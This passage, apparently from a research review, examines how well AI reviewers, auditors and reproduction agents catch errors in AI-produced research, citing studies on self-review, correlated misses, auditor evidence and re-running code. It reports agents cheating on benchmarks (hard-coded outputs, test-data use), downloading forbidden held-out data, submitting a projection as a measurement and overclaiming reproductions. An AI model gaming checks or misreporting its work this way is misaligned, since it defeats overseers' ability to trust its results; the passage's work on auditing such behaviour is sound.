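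Strong models may also have checked their work before answering. Lu and colleagues searched the answers for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models and 73% from the DeepSeek models, but in only 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. An error that the first check misses is probably one the model can't recognize, so the same model is likely to miss it again. If so, it still makes sense to use a different model as the reviewer, though not because models favor their own work.

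Verification helped more with mathematics and logic than with factual questions, where a judge needs much the same knowledge as the model that answered. Tracing a reported average to five result files is closer to a mathematics or logic problem, while deciding whether a baseline is fair for a particular field is closer to a factual question.

### Models that accept their own mistakes

In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open-weight models answered questions about medical images, such as where a finding was located. Each then judged its own answers in a new session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

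A model that accepts almost anything would also accept its own mistakes, so Jin and colleagues had all six models judge every wrong answer from all six. This gave 122,364 judgments on 20,394 answers, and the judges did not know which model had written each answer. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each judge was in general and for how convincing each model's mistakes were to the others. For all six judges, the odds of accepting a mistake were still 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the mistake was their own.

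Suppose a judge accepts 60% of other models' mistakes, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. At 2.3 times those odds, it would accept about 78% of its own mistakes, and at 8.5 times, about 93%. Every judgment took place in a new session with the author hidden, so those two precautions evidently don't remove the effect.

A general preference for its own answers could explain why a model accepts its own mistakes. Jin and colleagues tested this on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. The models favored their own correct answers, but on average the preference was 7.1 percentage points stronger for wrong ones. The evidence for that extra preference is modest. The 95% confidence interval for the percentage-point difference excluded zero for only three of the six models, and no single model's odds ratio was significant after correction for multiple tests. Roytburg and colleagues' re-examination of self-preference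 suggested that a model may also accept a wrong answer because it can't tell that the answer is wrong.

Another of their tests supports this explanation. When the same model retried questions it had answered wrong, without seeing its first answers, it repeated the original mistake or gave an answer compatible with it 79.0% of the time. In a follow-up sample of 1,503 wrong answers, it corrected only 8.3%. The model misread the image the same way each time, and a new session doesn't change how it reads images.

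Asking a narrower question worked better. The model first identifies a visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. A new session that sees neither answer then checks the image for that detail, and the result determines the verdict. With this method, the models accepted 39.5% of wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the best competing method. The same model can therefore review better without outside help, although the method still did poorly overall. It scored 61.2% on the average of the share of correct answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, where guessing would score 50%.

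In a research pipeline, "does the average include a result for seed 5?" is a narrow question, while "is this result reproducible?" leaves the reviewer to work out what to look for.

The results also show that accuracy can fall when a producer revises its work on a lenient reviewer's advice. Over five rounds of ordinary review and revision, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. Depending on the dataset, between 67% and 96% of the answers that were wrong at the start were still wrong at the end but had been accepted.

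Medical images are unusually hard: in a smaller comparison, the models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 points more often on them than on general images. The 71.0% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would accept a wrong research claim. The comparison between a model's own mistakes and other models' mistakes is more likely to apply to research claims.

### Three auditors that always agreed

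An audit of research agents seems to suggest the opposite. In *Automating ML for Science*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 12 hours each to improve published machine-learning models on 20 scientific benchmarks. After every run, an auditor, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the agent's complete log and files to look for cheating. Two of the four agents belong to the same model family as Claude Opus 4.6, so Zhong and colleagues checked whether it was lenient towards them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each audited the same 40 runs, half of each agent's total.

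All 120 verdicts from the three auditors were "clean", so the auditors did not differ in how often they raised false alarms on these runs. This doesn't show that they are equally good at finding errors, because an auditor that called everything clean would have agreed with them on all 40 runs.

Zhong and colleagues also tested the auditors on known cases of cheating. In an earlier pilot, agents had worked directly with the benchmarks' original code and data, and they cheated badly in five of 12 tasks. Some reported results on a favorable part of the test set, some used test data to make choices, and some hard-coded the final outputs. All three auditors flagged all five cases. People who read the 15 resulting audit reports agreed with their findings, as well as with those of 15 "clean" reports sampled from the main experiment.

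Catching all five cases is a good result on blatant cheating, but the auditors' instructions listed patterns that mirrored the kinds of cheating in the pilot. Five cases are also very few. An auditor that catches only 55% of such cases would still catch all five about 5% of the time.

The main runs may well have been free of cheating. The agents had no access to the test data, and a separate agent calculated their final scores, which removed most of the opportunities for cheating seen in the pilot. Lee and colleagues' benchmark used a broader standard that counted any mismatch between paper and code. Under that standard, one judge passed twice as many of the same 30 papers as a judge from another developer. Auditors from different model families can therefore agree completely on clear cases but differ on borderline ones, where a reliable verdict matters most.

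### When two reviewers miss the same error

A second reviewer adds nothing if it misses exactly the errors that the first one missed. Suppose the first reviewer misses a share p of the errors and the second misses a share q. Let ρ be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if knowing what one reviewer missed says nothing about what the other missed, and higher if they tend to miss the same errors. The share that both miss is:

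pq + ρ√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

The first term is what two independent reviewers would both miss by chance. The second is the extra overlap. If each reviewer misses half of the errors, the formula gives:

| Correlation | Both miss | At least one finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 35% | 65% |
| 0.8 | 45% | 55% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |

Song's results allow an estimate of the correlation for one real pair of reviewers. Opus 4.6 in a fresh session found 56 of the 150 errors, and GPT-5.4 found 64. They found 35 of the same errors, and both missed 65. Independent reviewers with the same scores would both have missed about 54, so the correlation is about 0.31. GPT-5.4, which comes from another company, therefore caught some errors that Opus 4.6 missed, but fewer than an independent reviewer with the same score would have.

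Two models' misses can be correlated even if the models have nothing in common, because some errors are harder for everyone. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 20% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 80%. If the reviewers are independent within each group, they both miss the same 34% of all errors, and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. Adding a third model does little to catch the hard errors. Giving the reviewers better evidence, or having them run the code, might help more.

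Training also seems to lead different models to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On another, where most questions had more options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture agreed on wrong answers more often.

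These percentages measure how often two models make the same mistake when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong, so they can't be used as ρ in the formula. They still weaken the case for treating agreement between reviewers as confirmation, because two models can agree on a wrong verdict far more often than chance would predict.

More accurate models also agreed more on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and used different architectures. A developer wants a reviewer that is both capable and different from the producer, and this finding suggests that the two aims conflict. Song's cheapest reviewer had the least overlap with Opus 4.6 but found the fewest errors.

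A checker that is less capable than the producer could also block sound work, because it could fail to recognize a correct answer to a question it would get wrong itself. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading others, the grader underrated stronger models for this reason. It also overrated weaker models, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it had made the same mistake.

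### An experiment that would separate the causes

Few of these tasks closely resemble checking research:

| Study | What the reviewers examined | Similarity to a reproducibility check | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Full logs, code and files from research runs | Very close | No test on subtle errors |
| Song | Code and documents with planted errors | Partial, since a research project also contains code and text | No plan, logs or result files |
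| Lu and colleagues | Answers to short problems | Some, for arithmetic and logic | One answer, with a known solution |
| Jin and colleagues | Answers about medical images | Little, beyond comparing a claim with evidence | Small models, and evidence that is hard to read |
| Kim and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions and job applications | Very little | Models answered or rated, and did not review |

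The closest match to research therefore provides the least information about difficult errors. The best evidence that models accept their own mistakes as correct comes from tasks quite unlike research.

Song calls for an experiment that varies the producer, the reviewer's model and the reviewer's context independently. In a research version of this experiment, two models could each carry out the same set of studies and save a plan, code, logs and result files. Researchers would plant errors in some of the studies, such as a dropped seed or a baseline score credited to the new method, and leave the others unchanged. Each model would then review all the work, including its own, with the same files and budget.

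Having both models produce work and review both their own and the other's separates the effect of using a different reviewer from differences in reviewing ability. In an invented example, model B finds 70% of the errors in anyone's work and model A finds 50%. If only A's work were tested, an outside reviewer would seem to add 20 percentage points. With both models' work included, self-review and review by the other model each find 60% of errors on average, which shows no benefit from using a different reviewer.

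In a second invented example, the difference between the models does matter:

| Reviewer | Errors found in A's work | Errors found in B's work |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 62% |
| B | 58% | 52% |

On average, the models find 51% of the errors in their own work and 60% in each other's. This 9-point benefit does not depend on which model is better overall. Jin and colleagues used this kind of crossed design for medical images, but always in new sessions. A version for research pipelines would add self-review in the original session, with the same files and instructions, to measure the effect of staying in that session. Withholding the plan from half of the reviewers would measure the effect of knowing it. Reviews of the sound studies would show how many of them each arrangement wrongly blocks.

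Such an experiment would have to be larger than Song's. A simple comparison of two separate groups needs about 475 errors in each to distinguish reliably between a detection rate of 51% and one of 60%. Having every reviewer examine the same errors would lower that number, and putting many errors into a few studies would raise it. Yang and colleagues' proposed test of ARIS calls for at least 12 paper drafts, and with only 12, each would need about 40 errors to reach 475.

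## What the checker must be able to see

A developer can also improve a checker by giving it better evidence, without changing its model or its session. The checker might receive only the finished report, or it might also get the code, the full logs and result files, or linked provenance records. Each level of access exposes more of the error in the five-seed example:

| What the checker receives | What it can find out |
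|---|---|
| Report alone | The producer claims a mean of 2.1 points over five seeds, and nothing contradicts the claim |
| Report and code | The analysis script loads only four result files, but the code doesn't show whether the fifth run finished |
| Full logs and result files | All five runs finished and the fifth came out at −2.1, if the checker looks in the right places |
| Linked provenance record | The entry for 2.1 points to four runs, while the plan lists five |

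Permission to run code is separate from access to files. A checker may have every file but no permission to execute anything, or it may be able to run the analysis script but have no plan to compare the script with.

### Agents' reports and the documents behind them

*Audit Without Verification* (Arslan, 2026) measured what an auditor loses when it reads agents' reports instead of the documents the agents worked from. The experiment simulated a supply chain with six steps, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Each step had its own agent, which filed a report. Arslan planted one defect at one of the first five steps, either a quantity that contradicted earlier figures or a missing record. An agent that noticed a problem described it and named the step where it thought the problem began.

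A separate model, Qwen3-30B, then tried to name that step. It read either the six reports, together with the initial paperwork, or the raw documentation of the same case. Arslan ran the experiment with two kinds of chain, one with GPT-4.1 Mini as the six agents and one with Claude Haiku 4.5. The table shows how often the auditor named the right step:

| Cases | From reports | From documents |
|---|---|---|
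| GPT-4.1 Mini chains, overall | 26.0% | 63.9% |
| At least one agent had named the right step | 70.5% | 76.7% |
| No agent had named the right step | 4.1% | 60.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 chains, overall | 63.2% | 63.3% |
| At least one agent had named the right step | 80.6% | 69.1% |
| No agent had named the right step | 8.7% | 69.4% |

When no agent in a GPT-4.1 Mini chain had named the right step, an auditor working from reports did much worse than guessing at random (20%) or always blaming the fifth step (31%). It failed because it nearly always picked a step that an agent had suggested. Across all cases, it did so 95% of the time.

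The documents showed no overall benefit for the Claude chains because two effects canceled out. The documents helped greatly when the agents were wrong, but when an agent was right, the auditor did better working from reports, since it could adopt a correct conclusion that it often failed to reach by itself.

An auditor that reads only reports also depends on the agents to flag problems. Arslan tested this on cases without a defect, telling the auditor that there might be nothing to find. The auditor blamed no step in the 7,996 cases where no agent had flagged a problem. Where an agent had falsely flagged one, the auditor wrongly blamed a step in 34.4% of cases on the GPT chains and 62.6% on the Claude chains. A research producer that drops a seed normally doesn't flag a problem, so an auditor that behaved like this would probably approve the paper.

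The auditor's instructions also affected its results. On the GPT chains' reports, it located 26.0% of the real defects when Arslan told it that a defect existed, and 38.2% when the instructions left open whether there was one. The change made no difference on the Claude chains. On clean cases with no alarms, the auditor usually accepted the false premise when told that a defect existed. A developer can avoid this problem by asking whether the evidence supports a claim, without implying that it doesn't.

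### When to remove the agents' conclusions

Reports and raw documents differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show which difference caused the failures. Arslan therefore deleted a single clause from each report, the one that named the suspected step, and left the agents' observations unchanged. The auditor's accuracy changed as follows (the last column comes from unrounded rates):

| Chain | Agents' suggestions | With the clause | Without it | Change (points) |
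|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% | +41.2 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | Right | 70.5% | 55.7% | −14.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% | +26.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Right | 80.6% | 71.6% | −9.0 |

"Right" means that at least one agent had named the correct step. Deleting the clause brought the auditor up to 45.2% on the GPT chains, which recovered most of what it had lost but was below the 60.3% it reached from the documents.

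Whether deletion helps overall depends on how often the agents are wrong. Let p be the share of cases in which their suggestions are wrong. On the GPT chains, the expected change in accuracy is:

41.2p − 14.7(1 − p)

This is zero when p = 14.7 / (41.2 + 14.7), or about 0.26, so deletion helps once the agents' conclusions are wrong more than about 26% of the time. The same calculation for the Claude chains gives about 25%.

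The overall results fit this pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents missed the right step in 27% of cases, just above the break-even point, and deletion raised the auditor's accuracy only from 63.2% to 63.5%. GPT-4.1 Mini agents missed it in 59.5% of cases, and deletion raised accuracy from 26.0% to 35.5%. The formula predicts about twice that rise for the GPT chains, so the overall rates apparently include cases that the split results leave out.

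The 26% break-even point is uncertain. It could be as low as 9% or as high as 42% at opposite ends of the 95% confidence intervals for the gain and the loss, and it varied with the task and the auditor. In a second simulation, where six vendors' agents built, tested and released software, deletion added 47.7 and 61.1 points when the agents were wrong. When they were right, the changes were −1.7 and +4.0 points, neither clearly different from zero. If deletion does no harm there, it is worth doing even when the agents are seldom wrong. Arslan attributes these results to the software records, which held enough evidence to locate the defect without help.

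Stronger auditors had the same problem. Arslan gave GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 about 200 cases from each group in the supply-chain simulation. When the agents were wrong, deletion helped both auditors on both kinds of chain, by 8.5 to 39.0 points. But when the agents in the GPT-4.1 Mini chains were right, deletion hurt one auditor by 30.0 points and the other by 17.5. With a loss of 30 points, the break-even point would be between 43% and 56%. A developer would need to measure both effects in their own pipeline, on cases with known answers, before deciding what to remove.

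These results come from simulated supply and software chains, not research pipelines. Finding where a known kind of defect entered a process also differs from deciding whether a reported result is reproducible. Splitting the results by whether the agents were right is an exploratory analysis, and the groups depend on the agents' own output rather than random assignment. Arslan had preregistered a different hypothesis, about shared responsibility in longer chains, which the data did not support.

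The deletion test is stronger evidence than the comparison of reports with documents, because the auditor saw the same cases with and without one clause. Arslan later repeated the deletion test with both versions shuffled together in a single run and got nearly the same gains. The software simulation and the test of stronger auditors also followed plans fixed before data collection.

### Adding code, with and without running it

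A research checker usually has access to more than reports. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built MechEvalAgent, a checker that receives a project's plan, code, data and report, and can run the code. They tested it on 30 projects in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. Agents had produced 20 of the projects and human researchers the other ten.

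Three of the authors also evaluated the projects, one person per project, using the same pass-or-fail checklist and running the code themselves. MechEvalAgent agreed with them more than 80% of the time. Two limited versions, one that saw only the report and one that saw the code but couldn't run it, agreed with them about 45% of the time on average, no better than tossing a coin for each item.

The two restricted versions tended to fail items that the human evaluators passed. Too little evidence led to false blocks here, whereas Arslan's auditor accepted the wrong explanations it read. The checklist may have contributed to the false blocks because it had no option for insufficient evidence. The comparison also favors the full system because the human evaluators, whose judgments served as the standard, had run the code too.

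MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that the human evaluators reported, and another 51 that they missed. One of the 51 resembles the dropped seed. A research agent reported a correlation of 0.66, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72 when it repeated the evaluation. The research agent had used only the first 20 examples without disclosing it, and the human evaluator had noticed nothing wrong.

MechEvalAgent also missed 20 problems that people found. In one project, the report presented an effect of +0.13 as applying to the whole task, but the figure came from translation alone. This kind of error, a real value in the wrong place, was the most common one that Alfaqeeh and colleagues found in agent-written papers. The 51 extra problems also lack independent confirmation, because the same three authors judged whether the checker's findings were correct.

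Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *FactReview*, found a much smaller benefit from running code. Their system extracts a paper's claims and checks them against the literature, the derivations, the experimental design and the code. Where possible, it also runs the code. On the 28 papers in this test that had code, they compared the full system with a version that could not run anything:

| Measure | With execution | Without execution |
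|---|---|---|
| Flawed or questionable claims wrongly labeled as supported | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| Supported claims correctly labeled as supported | 80.0% | 76.8% |

Running the code reduced false acceptances and helped the system confirm sound claims, but only slightly. One reason is that the system completed at least one experiment for 14 of the 28 papers and obtained valid evidence about a claim for only eight. The averages also include the other 20 papers.

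FactReview counts the result of a run as evidence only if it matches the claim in three respects:

(dₒ, mₒ, θₒ) = (d꜀, m꜀, θ꜀)

Here d is the dataset and the part of it used, m is the metric and how the code computes it, and θ is the model tested. The subscript o marks the run and c marks the claim. This rule stops the system from rejecting a paper because a different experiment gave a different number. For the five-seed claim, a developer should add the list of seeds to the rule, because an average over four seeds can have the same dataset, metric and model as an average over five.

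Running the code helped FactReview check a paper about generating 3D city scenes from written instructions. FactReview gave the program the same scene twice, once with the instruction "university campus" and once with "industrial district". Both runs produced images, but the program passed an identical description to the part that drew the buildings. Checking only that the program ran without errors would have missed this. FactReview questioned the paper's claim about text control, while a model that had read the paper and some documentation in a single pass labeled the claim as supported.

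### Code that returns the right number for the wrong reason

Running code can also give false reassurance. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 188 code repositories from AutoSOTA, a system that tries to improve published machine-learning models automatically. They had to set aside 92 of them, 79 because a dataset or trained model was unavailable, ten because there was no source code, and three because there was no report.

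Re-running the code reproduced the reported numbers for 33 of the remaining 96. But in eight of those 33, the code contradicted the report in some other way. A checker that only compared numbers would have passed all eight. Shen and colleagues' checker, ReAgent, caught seven of them by reading the code and comparing it with the claims.

In another of their examples, a report credited a lower error to one technique, but the code used a different one. Re-running the code can confirm the lower error without exposing the false explanation. The producer in the five-seed example makes a similar mistake in the analysis. Its script reliably returns 2.1, but the sentence in the paper describes a different calculation.

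ReAgent also separates a failed check from evidence of an error. One report gave an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent got 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model was a web page saved under the wrong name, so ReAgent could run only the final evaluation step. It classified the claim as blocked instead of mismatched. The report may have been accurate, but nobody could confirm that from the files.

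The 92 excluded repositories show the risk of waiting until research is finished to check it. If the producer doesn't save the data and model when the work is done, even a better checker can't replace them later. The exclusions also mean that the results for the other 96 repositories may not represent AutoSOTA's output as a whole.

### Logs and linked records

Outside checkers often can't see how an agent arrived at its results. Of the systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 83% released code but only 38% released seeds or traces. A checker inside the pipeline can see more if the developer saves every log and gives the checker access.

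*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system built around such records. The system works in rounds, each testing one hypothesis through a series of requests to specialist agents. After every request, it stores the agents' conversations, the results and the current report, and saves each version of the code under a label that identifies the round and request. An auditor can start from a claim in the final report, find the round that tested it, and open the relevant output and code.

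To test whether these records help, Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from a report on classifying variable stars and corrupted 25 of them, making five versions with different selections of corrupted claims. Each corruption changed a number or sample size, exaggerated an effect, removed a caveat or described a validation that never happened. GPT-5.6 Sol then labeled every claim as supported, misrepresented or uncertain.

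With the structured records, the auditor's average F1 was 0.965. An auditor that caught 24 of the 25 corrupted claims and raised one false alarm would score about the same. With the report alone, F1 fell to 0.268. If at least half of the claims it flagged were in fact corrupted, the auditor caught only about four or five of the 25. It may have labeled some of the others "uncertain", which also counted as a miss.

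Queen and colleagues repeated the test on two other research systems. Kosmos provided executed notebooks, transcripts and output files. The other, a coding agent, had left its logs, code and results in a single unstructured folder. The same auditor model scored lower on both systems' records than on DiscoveryAgent's, and its lead over the other two GPT-5.6 models they tried, Terra and Luna, was larger.

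The errors that the auditors missed show why having all the files may not be enough:

| Corruption | Audits that caught it | Where the evidence was |
|---|---|---|
| Kosmos: data coverage raised from 44.3% to 58.7% | 3 of 6 | The summary only pointed to another file that held the true value |
| Kosmos: confusion between two rare classes lowered from 43% to 34% | 5 of 9 | In a notebook's output, not the main results table |
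| Coding agent: scores for rare classes inflated | 7 of 9 | In summaries that mixed results from several model versions |
| Coding agent: warning removed about using the same data to choose and evaluate a model | 0 of 3 | Scattered across separate experiments |

This comparison between systems is less controlled than the one between records and the report alone. Each system's report contained different claims, so some corruptions may have been easier to find than others. DiscoveryAgent still did better after Queen and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, but they were testing their own system, and all the claims came from one classification task.

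The corruptions were also easier to expose than many real errors. Queen and colleagues altered the reports after the research was finished, so the correct information usually remained in the records. If an agent makes a mistake during the analysis, the report and the records may agree and both be wrong. An F1 of 0.965 therefore doesn't mean that the auditor would find 96% of a producer's own mistakes.

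The score is also higher because half of the claims in the test were wrong. If only 5% were wrong, about 44% of the flags raised by an auditor with the same error rates would be false alarms.

Audits of completed DiscoveryAgent projects found some errors in the original work. In a genetics project, the agent needed to identify genes descended from a common ancestor, but it grouped genes by the first letters of their names, so it treated every gene beginning with "CD" as one family. This invalidated the round's conclusion. The example shows that records can help expose a flawed method, but not how often they do.

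### People working with an audit agent

Queen and colleagues also tested whether an audit agent helps human reviewers. They generated a paper from one of DiscoveryAgent's research runs and planted 36 errors in it, leaving out any that seemed too easy or nearly impossible to find. Eight machine-learning researchers each had an hour to review it. Four received the paper and code, while the other four also had the stored records and an audit agent that could search them.

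| Average per person | Paper and code | With records and an audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Planted errors found | 0.25 | 3.50 |

One of the 21 problems reported by the group without the agent matched a planted error, compared with 14 of 33 in the group with it. Some of the other reported problems may have been real faults that the researchers had not planted.

The difference is large, but the study doesn't show that the records caused it. Queen and colleagues had told the first group not to use any AI tools, so the second group had both better evidence and an AI assistant. Separating these effects would take another group whose AI assistant could see only the paper and code. Four people per group is also too few for a reliable estimate. Even the second group found only about one in ten of the planted errors in the hour allowed.

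Another audit exposed a more serious problem than any of the planted errors. DiscoveryAgent was predicting how mutations affect proteins in the ProteinGym benchmark. An audit agent traced some stored predictions to a download of the benchmark's held-out test data, which the research agent's instructions had forbidden. The records showed which round the download happened in. The researchers returned to an earlier saved state, blocked the sites the research agent could use to get the data, and repeated the later rounds.

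A checker that saw only the final code might have found the stored predictions without knowing where they came from. The download log connected them to the test data. The record also let the researchers keep the first five rounds instead of discarding the whole project.

### Better evidence or a better reviewer

Arslan's results allow a rough comparison between improving the evidence and improving the auditor. These are the scores on cases where no agent had named the right step:

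| Auditor and evidence | GPT-4.1 Mini chains | Claude Haiku 4.5 chains |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, reports | 4.1% | 8.7% |
| GPT-5, reports | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reports | 13.5% | 46.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, documents | 60.3% | 69.4% |

The weaker model with the documents did far better than either stronger model with the reports. The stronger models saw only a sample of the cases, but sampling alone does not easily explain such large gaps. But on the cases where the agents were right, the documents helped much less or not at all.

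Access isn't the only thing that matters, because checkers with the same evidence can perform very differently. Shen and colleagues gave ReAgent and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the same repositories and the same underlying model, GPT-5.4. They also adapted an auditing method from Luo and colleagues that reads code without running it. The following counts, worked out from the accuracy and recall they report, show how each system judged whether the code was consistent with the report:

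| Checker | Inconsistent repositories flagged (of 28) | Consistent repositories flagged (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 |
| Codex | 19 | 47 |
| Adapted auditing method | 28 | 66 |

The adapted method caught every inconsistent repository by flagging nearly everything. ReAgent caught more errors than Codex and raised far fewer false alarms. ReAgent first lists each claim's method, data, settings and reported result, then looks for the corresponding code. Shen and colleagues both developed ReAgent and made the final decisions about which repositories were inconsistent, so an independent test might show a smaller advantage.

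Yue and colleagues found a similar difference on 300 papers. FactReview wrongly labeled 6.8% of flawed or questionable claims as supported, compared with 15.3% for Codex. Both used GPT-5.5 and had the same materials, instructions and budget. In FactReview, a model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and a program then applies fixed rules to choose the verdict. When the model chose the verdict instead, using the same evidence and rules, this error rate rose to 12.4%.

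When the checker would otherwise have only the producer's account, better evidence therefore seems more valuable than a stronger model. Once the checker can see the plan, code and results, how it compares them with the claims matters a great deal. None of these researchers gave a producer and a separate checker the same full records and compared their reviews, so a producer that had to work through its own records as systematically might do as well as a separate agent.

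### What to hand over and what to withhold

A drawback of giving the checker a complete log is that it includes the producer's conclusions. Arslan's auditor did badly when those conclusions were wrong. Queen and colleagues' auditor did very well with access to the agents' full conversations, but the researchers had altered claims only in the report. The conclusions in the conversations predated those changes, so they mostly helped the auditor.

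Bai and colleagues withhold the report from the agent that repeats an experiment. Otherwise it could copy the reported result, or work backwards from it, without doing the work. A separate agent then compares the new results with the originals. A developer could apply the same idea to the five-seed example by releasing the material in stages:

| Material | When the checker gets it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
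| Approved plan, including seeds 1 to 5 | At the start | It shows that there should be five results |
| All result files and the dataset version for each run | At the start | The checker can calculate the average itself |
| Logs of commands, crashes and retries | At the start | They may show a valid reason to exclude a run |
| Analysis script | After the checker has listed the runs to include | Otherwise it may copy the producer's list of four |
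| Reported average of 2.1 | After the checker has recorded its own result | Otherwise it may look for a way to get 2.1 |
| Producer's explanation for excluding seed 5 | After the checker has recorded its own result | It could be correct, but the checker should test it against the logs |
| Producer's statement that it has verified the result | Not at all | It adds no evidence |

The plan matters most, because without it a checker may overlook a missing result, as Waks and Glocker's judges did. With this material, the checker can find the dropped seed by following the same steps as the MatHarness Auditor. It should reject the claim if the logs contain no reason for the omission.

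In the variant where the fifth run loaded an outdated dataset, the checker should see the log entry "seed 5 used version 2, all others used version 3" from the start, because it is an observation. "Seed 5 is invalid" is the producer's conclusion, which the checker can see later. Arslan recommends storing observations and conclusions in separate fields, so that a pipeline can hide the conclusions from an auditor without losing them. The checker can then ask for a new run of seed 5 on the correct data, instead of accepting the exclusion or accusing the producer of hiding a bad result.

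If someone has deleted one of the five result files behind a claim, the checker should name the missing file and report that it can't verify the claim, instead of rejecting the claim or averaging the remaining four files.

Releasing the producer's explanation later could avoid some of the loss Arslan measured when agents' correct conclusions disappeared. But the checker might defer to the producer once it reads the explanation, so the pipeline should keep the checker's first finding and require specific evidence for any change. Neither Arslan nor Bai and colleagues tested this two-stage version, so a developer should first try it on studies with known errors and on sound studies with justified exclusions.

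## Whether agents can re-run research well enough to check it

Access to the plan, code and data helps a checker only if it can re-run the work correctly. An agent that installs the wrong version of a library may get a different number and then blame the producer. Researchers have mostly studied how often such mistakes happen by asking agents to reproduce published papers, which means getting someone else's code to work on a new machine.

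### Five steps and how each can fail

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBridge*, had agents re-run experiments from recent machine-learning papers. Their records supply most of the examples of failure here:

1. Fix the target number and the tolerance. The checker writes down which result it is testing, under what settings, and how far a re-run may differ from it. If it chooses the tolerance after seeing the new result, it can make almost anything pass or fail.
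2. Rebuild the environment. On six image-recognition tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 couldn't install a set of libraries that worked with the available GPUs, so it produced no results.
3. Run the experiment. On a statistics paper, Claude Opus 5 found that the full job would exceed its time limit. It ran 55 rounds at each setting, although its plan called for 100.
4. Trace the new number to its computation. In one attempt, a stage of training took about 32.5 seconds, but the agent reported 206, a projection from a partial run. It submitted the projection as a measurement.
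5. Compare the new number with the target. Claude Sonnet 5 added up four distances where it should have averaged them, and reported 60 instead of 15. The paper hadn't said how to combine them.

### Success rates on machine-learning papers

*RECLAIM* measures how often agents complete all five steps on 100 papers from the 2025 NeurIPS conference. For each paper, the researchers chose one result in advance, normally from the experiment that needed the least computation while still supporting the paper's central claim, and set a limit on GPU time. The agent received the paper, links to whatever its authors had released and the number to reproduce, but had to work out the experimental settings itself. For 62 of the papers, the agent's number had to fall within the authors' stated tolerance, or within 5% if they stated none. For most of the others, the agent had to beat a baseline or clear a threshold.

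Success depended on what the authors had released:

| Agent | Code, data and trained model (34 papers) | Code and data only (33 papers) | No code (33 papers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 41% | 27% | 12% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 26% | 27% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 15% | 18% | 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 9% | 15% | 6% |

The researchers tested four models from 2026 but left out Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of cost, so the strongest current agents might do better. Each agent tried each paper only once, so small differences between agents are unreliable.

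Failed attempts used only 29% of their GPU budget on average, so lack of computing time doesn't explain most of the failures. In 63 of the 400 attempts, the agent implemented the method itself and never checked any part of it against a number in the paper. In 46 it ran the wrong experiment, and in 38 it measured the wrong released file, such as a different version of the trained model. Agents that successfully rebuilt a method tended to check the rebuilt part against a published value before using more GPU time.

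The agents were also poor judges of their own attempts. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 successful reproductions, but the benchmark's auditor confirmed only 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19, but the auditor credited it with 27. So a checker's report that it could not reproduce a result also needs checking.

Wang and colleagues report much higher success rates, partly because they tested agents only on results that people had already reproduced. They took 1,029 results from 36 papers accepted at the ICML conference in 2026. Depending on the condition, the agent received either the papers' original code or a package that Opus 5 had prepared, with repaired code, installation scripts, a launch script for each experiment and a guide to the settings.

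| Agent | Original code | Prepared package |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.5% | 93.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.3% | 91.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.6% | 90.8% |

These failures give a rough estimate of how often a checker would wrongly block sound work. They include some cases where the number matched but an auditor rejected how the agent obtained it. Some failures are unavoidable because the test used a 95% interval, which excludes about 5% of correct re-runs. Opus 5 failed on 5.3% of results when it had the package, so it may have had little room to improve.

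Suppose a checker reviews 100 claims, of which 30 are wrong, and blocks every claim it can't reproduce. Suppose also that it never reproduces a wrong number. Its failure rate on sound work then determines how much a block means:

| Checker | Failure rate on sound work | Sound claims blocked (of 70) | Share of blocked claims that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 with the package | 5.3% | 4 | 89% |
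| Opus 5 with the original code | 10.8% | 8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash with the original code | 32.4% | 23 | 57% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash on papers with everything released | 59% | 41 | 42% |

The last row assumes that all 34 papers were sound, which nobody has confirmed. Even so, a checker that failed this often would block more sound claims than wrong ones.

### How people verified the results first

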